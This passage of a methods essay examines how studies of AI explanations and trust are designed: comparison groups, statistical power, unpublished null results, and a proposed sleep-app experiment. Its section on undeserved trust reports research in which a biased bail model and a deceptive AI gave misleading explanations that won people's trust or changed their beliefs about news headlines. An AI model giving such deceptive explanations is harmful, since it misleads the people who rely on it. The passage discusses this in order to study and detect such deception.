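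The choice of comparison can matter just as much in studies of trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation. Contrastive explanations, which say why the software did one thing rather than another, produced more trust than full ones. A company that tested only full and contrastive explanations might conclude that its new contrastive ones build trust, when they had only restored some of the trust that the full ones had lost.

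Some studies compare the same people's responses under different conditions. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores were higher when people received explanations, whatever the format, than in a baseline phase without them. But people also reported being more familiar with the system. If the baseline came first, some of the increase in trust may have come from practice with the system.

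The right comparison group depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to know how people react to an unexplained system should tell the comparison group nothing. In a study of a European sleep app, showing that group an ordinary privacy notice is more useful, because the GDPR requires the company to tell users how it uses their data.

### What a null result is worth

Even with a good comparison group, a study may be too small to find an effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Atf and Lewis's correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust can be converted into a difference between two groups of equal size:

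d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.388 / 0.981 ≈ 0.40

The two AI groups in the SleepOptima experiment had 81 and 76 people, or 157 in all. In groups of that size, a true difference of 0.40 is about 2.5 standard errors:

0.40 × √(81 × 76 / 157) ≈ 2.5

The usual significance test requires an observed difference of about two standard errors. Because of sampling error, a true difference of 2.5 standard errors would pass this test only about 70 per cent of the time. A true d of 0.20 would pass about 24 per cent of the time. If the researchers had dropped the human-expert group and put 120 people in each AI group, they would have had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.40.

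A null result from such a study is weak evidence of no effect. It would occur about 95 per cent of the time if explanation had no effect and about 30 per cent of the time if the true effect were d = 0.40. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should then be only about 76 per cent confident that explanation has no effect.

However, the figures that Rosenberger and colleagues published give a 95 per cent interval of about -0.52 to 0.11 standard deviations for the change in stated willingness to share data. This excludes an increase of 0.40 in willingness but not in trust. If trust rose by 0.40 and a fifth of that gain carried over to willingness, willingness would rise by only 0.08, which is within the interval.

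Small groups are common in related research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, which had an average of 309 participants. A study of that size with three equal groups would have about 103 people in each. That is enough to detect an effect of d = 0.40 about 80 per cent of the time, but detecting an effect of d = 0.20 as reliably would take about 390 people per group.

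### Short encounters with invented services

The SleepOptima study took about six and a half minutes and used an imaginary app. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) argues that experiments on trust commonly leave out two essentials, risk and change over time. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, people with nothing at stake may be reporting only a good first impression. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have paid little attention to how people's reliance on AI develops. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI.

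Low stakes may make uninformative explanations look more effective than they are. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) cites 1978 experiments by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on the reasons people give one another. Uninformative reasons stopped working when the stakes were raised, but informative ones still worked. People might therefore accept an uninformative explanation from an imaginary food recommender but not from a real app that asks about depression.

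A short experiment still resembles setting up an app fairly well, since people often decide within minutes what to enter. But it can't show whether people stop reading explanations after seeing many of them, or whether an explanation makes them more forgiving of a data breach months later. The two weeks of loyalty-site records and the week of cookie-banner data described earlier are closer to ordinary use, but they recorded clicks and consent rather than trust.

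In longer studies, average trust can rise because less trusting users drop out. Suppose 1,000 users begin with an average trust of 4.0, and the 300 who leave have an average of 3.0. The remaining 700 average about 4.4, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers must therefore compare the answers of those who stay with their own earlier answers, and report how many people left each group.

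Studies can follow people for months. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) asked people in 2022 how willing they would be to donate their social media data in imaginary situations, then invited the same people to donate real data nine months later.

### Studies that nobody publishes

Journals may be more likely to accept a study that finds an effect, and researchers may not bother to write up one that doesn't. This can greatly inflate the average effect in a meta-analysis. Suppose that explanation truly raises trust by a d of 0.20, and many teams test it with 80 people per group. About 24 per cent of them will find a significant increase, and by chance their results will overestimate the effect, with an average d of about 0.40. If journals publish only these studies, a meta-analysis will find an effect about twice the true size. If they also publish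 a fifth of the other studies, the average will be about 0.30.

The inflated figure in this example happens to match Atf and Lewis's result, but that does not show the true effect is half as large. They used a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision, to look for missing studies. Small studies are less precise, so their results should spread widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the plot has a gap.

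Atf and Lewis interpreted their symmetrical plot as a sign of minimal publication bias, but the plot can't rule that bias out. If most studies are about the same size and weak results go unpublished, the average for the whole group rises without leaving a gap among the smallest studies. Researchers may also measure trust in several ways and report only the strongest result, which can inflate the results of large and small studies alike. When true effects vary as much as they seem to here, the points scatter so widely that a gap is hard to see.

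Atf and Lewis also searched only for journal and conference papers. They excluded studies without the necessary statistics, so they could have left out papers that described an effect as "not significant" without giving figures.

Researchers do publish disappointing results, including those of the SleepOptima and robo-adviser experiments. Rosenberger and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data. If every team did this, reviewers could look for registered studies with no reported results and ask the researchers what they found.

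### Trust in systems that do not deserve it

The most serious problem is that few studies test a bad system as well as a good one. If every participant judges the same good system, a rise in trust could mean that the explanation helped them judge it well, or that it would have persuaded them to trust any system. Including a bad system would show which is right, whereas larger samples and complete records would not.

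In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built a bad model to predict which defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It used race and gender, the two factors that law students most wanted such a model to leave out, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to include. The researchers then showed 41 law students either the model or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

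| What students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each explanation matched the model's predictions in at least 97 per cent of cases. This was possible because race and gender are correlated with other facts about a person, so a rule that leaves them out can produce nearly the same decisions. If two facts always went together, an explanation could match every decision while citing the acceptable fact instead of the one the model used. Facebook's explanations could similarly cite a common interest and omit a sensitive one.

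The groups had only about ten students each, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model from several angles, such as how it treats defendants of different races. They tried this with six other students, and only one trusted the model. The result is promising, but six people are far too few to show that the remedy works.

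In a much larger study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged news headlines or trivia before and after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by an estimated 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and by another 0.32 if the AI gave a deceptive explanation. When the AI called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with an explanation. Explanations with faulty logic were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

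Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones. This comparison is less convincing because honest explanations may often have confirmed what people already thought, leaving less to change. The study also measured belief in the headlines rather than whether explanations made people trust the AI.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied a classifier's accuracy and how faithfully its explanations reflected its reasoning. Explanations did not raise trust in any version, and people distrusted a classifier that was right only 3 per cent of the time, whatever explanation they saw. But they could compare its answers with their own judgement, whereas users of a sleep app cannot see where the company sends their medication list. Misleading explanations of data use are therefore likely to be harder to detect.

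Even when people can examine an answer, they may judge it badly. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that people's trust in AI-generated answers did not always match the answers' quality. Naming sources raised trust most, though only for factual or technical questions.

Research on AI advice has a better measure than average trust. Some studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed record how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. Researchers could study data sharing the same way, by measuring how much data people give to a service that handles it well and how much they withhold from one that does not.

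### A study that would test the claim

A better study would use a working sleep app and randomly assign people to one of eight versions. These would combine three differences:

- good or bad data practices
- an ordinary privacy notice or a clear explanation of those practices
- fixed settings or working controls over the release, access and use of data

The good versions of the app would keep answers on the user's phone, while the bad versions would also send them to an advertising firm. Participants would enter their own information, because they would not need to trust anyone if they had nothing at risk. To limit the harm, a contract would forbid the firm from contacting participants and require it to delete everything afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve the plan. The ordinary notice would also mention the firm, in the usual small print, so the study would compare a poor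 disclosure with a clear one.

The researchers would measure trust and distrust at set-up and after one week, one month and three months, asking separately about the app's advice and its treatment of data. They would also test whether participants knew where their answers went, and record which sensitive questions participants answered, what they deleted and when they left.

Suppose that the app asks 20 sensitive questions. The average numbers answered might look like this:

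| | Ordinary notice | Explanation that improves judgement | Explanation that only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data practices | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Bad data practices | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Average | 12 | 11.5 | 15 |

A company that looked only at average sharing would choose the persuasive explanation, because the other one slightly reduces the total. But the other explanation leads people to share more data with the app that treats them well and less with the one that does not. Comparing sharing between the two apps would also show whether controls improve people's judgement or only make them feel safe.

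Such a study would need about 3,140 participants, or 392 per version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an explanation raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations more for good practices than for bad ones. If 30 per cent were likely to drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,500. The same participants would allow an equally powerful test of control. Testing whether explanation and control improve judgement more when combined would take about four times as many participants, so that question should probably wait.

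A null result would also be informative with 3,140 people. If explanations had no effect on trust in the good versions, the 95 per cent interval would typically run from about -0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations. That would rule out even the small benefit of 0.2, which the SleepOptima experiment would have missed about three times in four.
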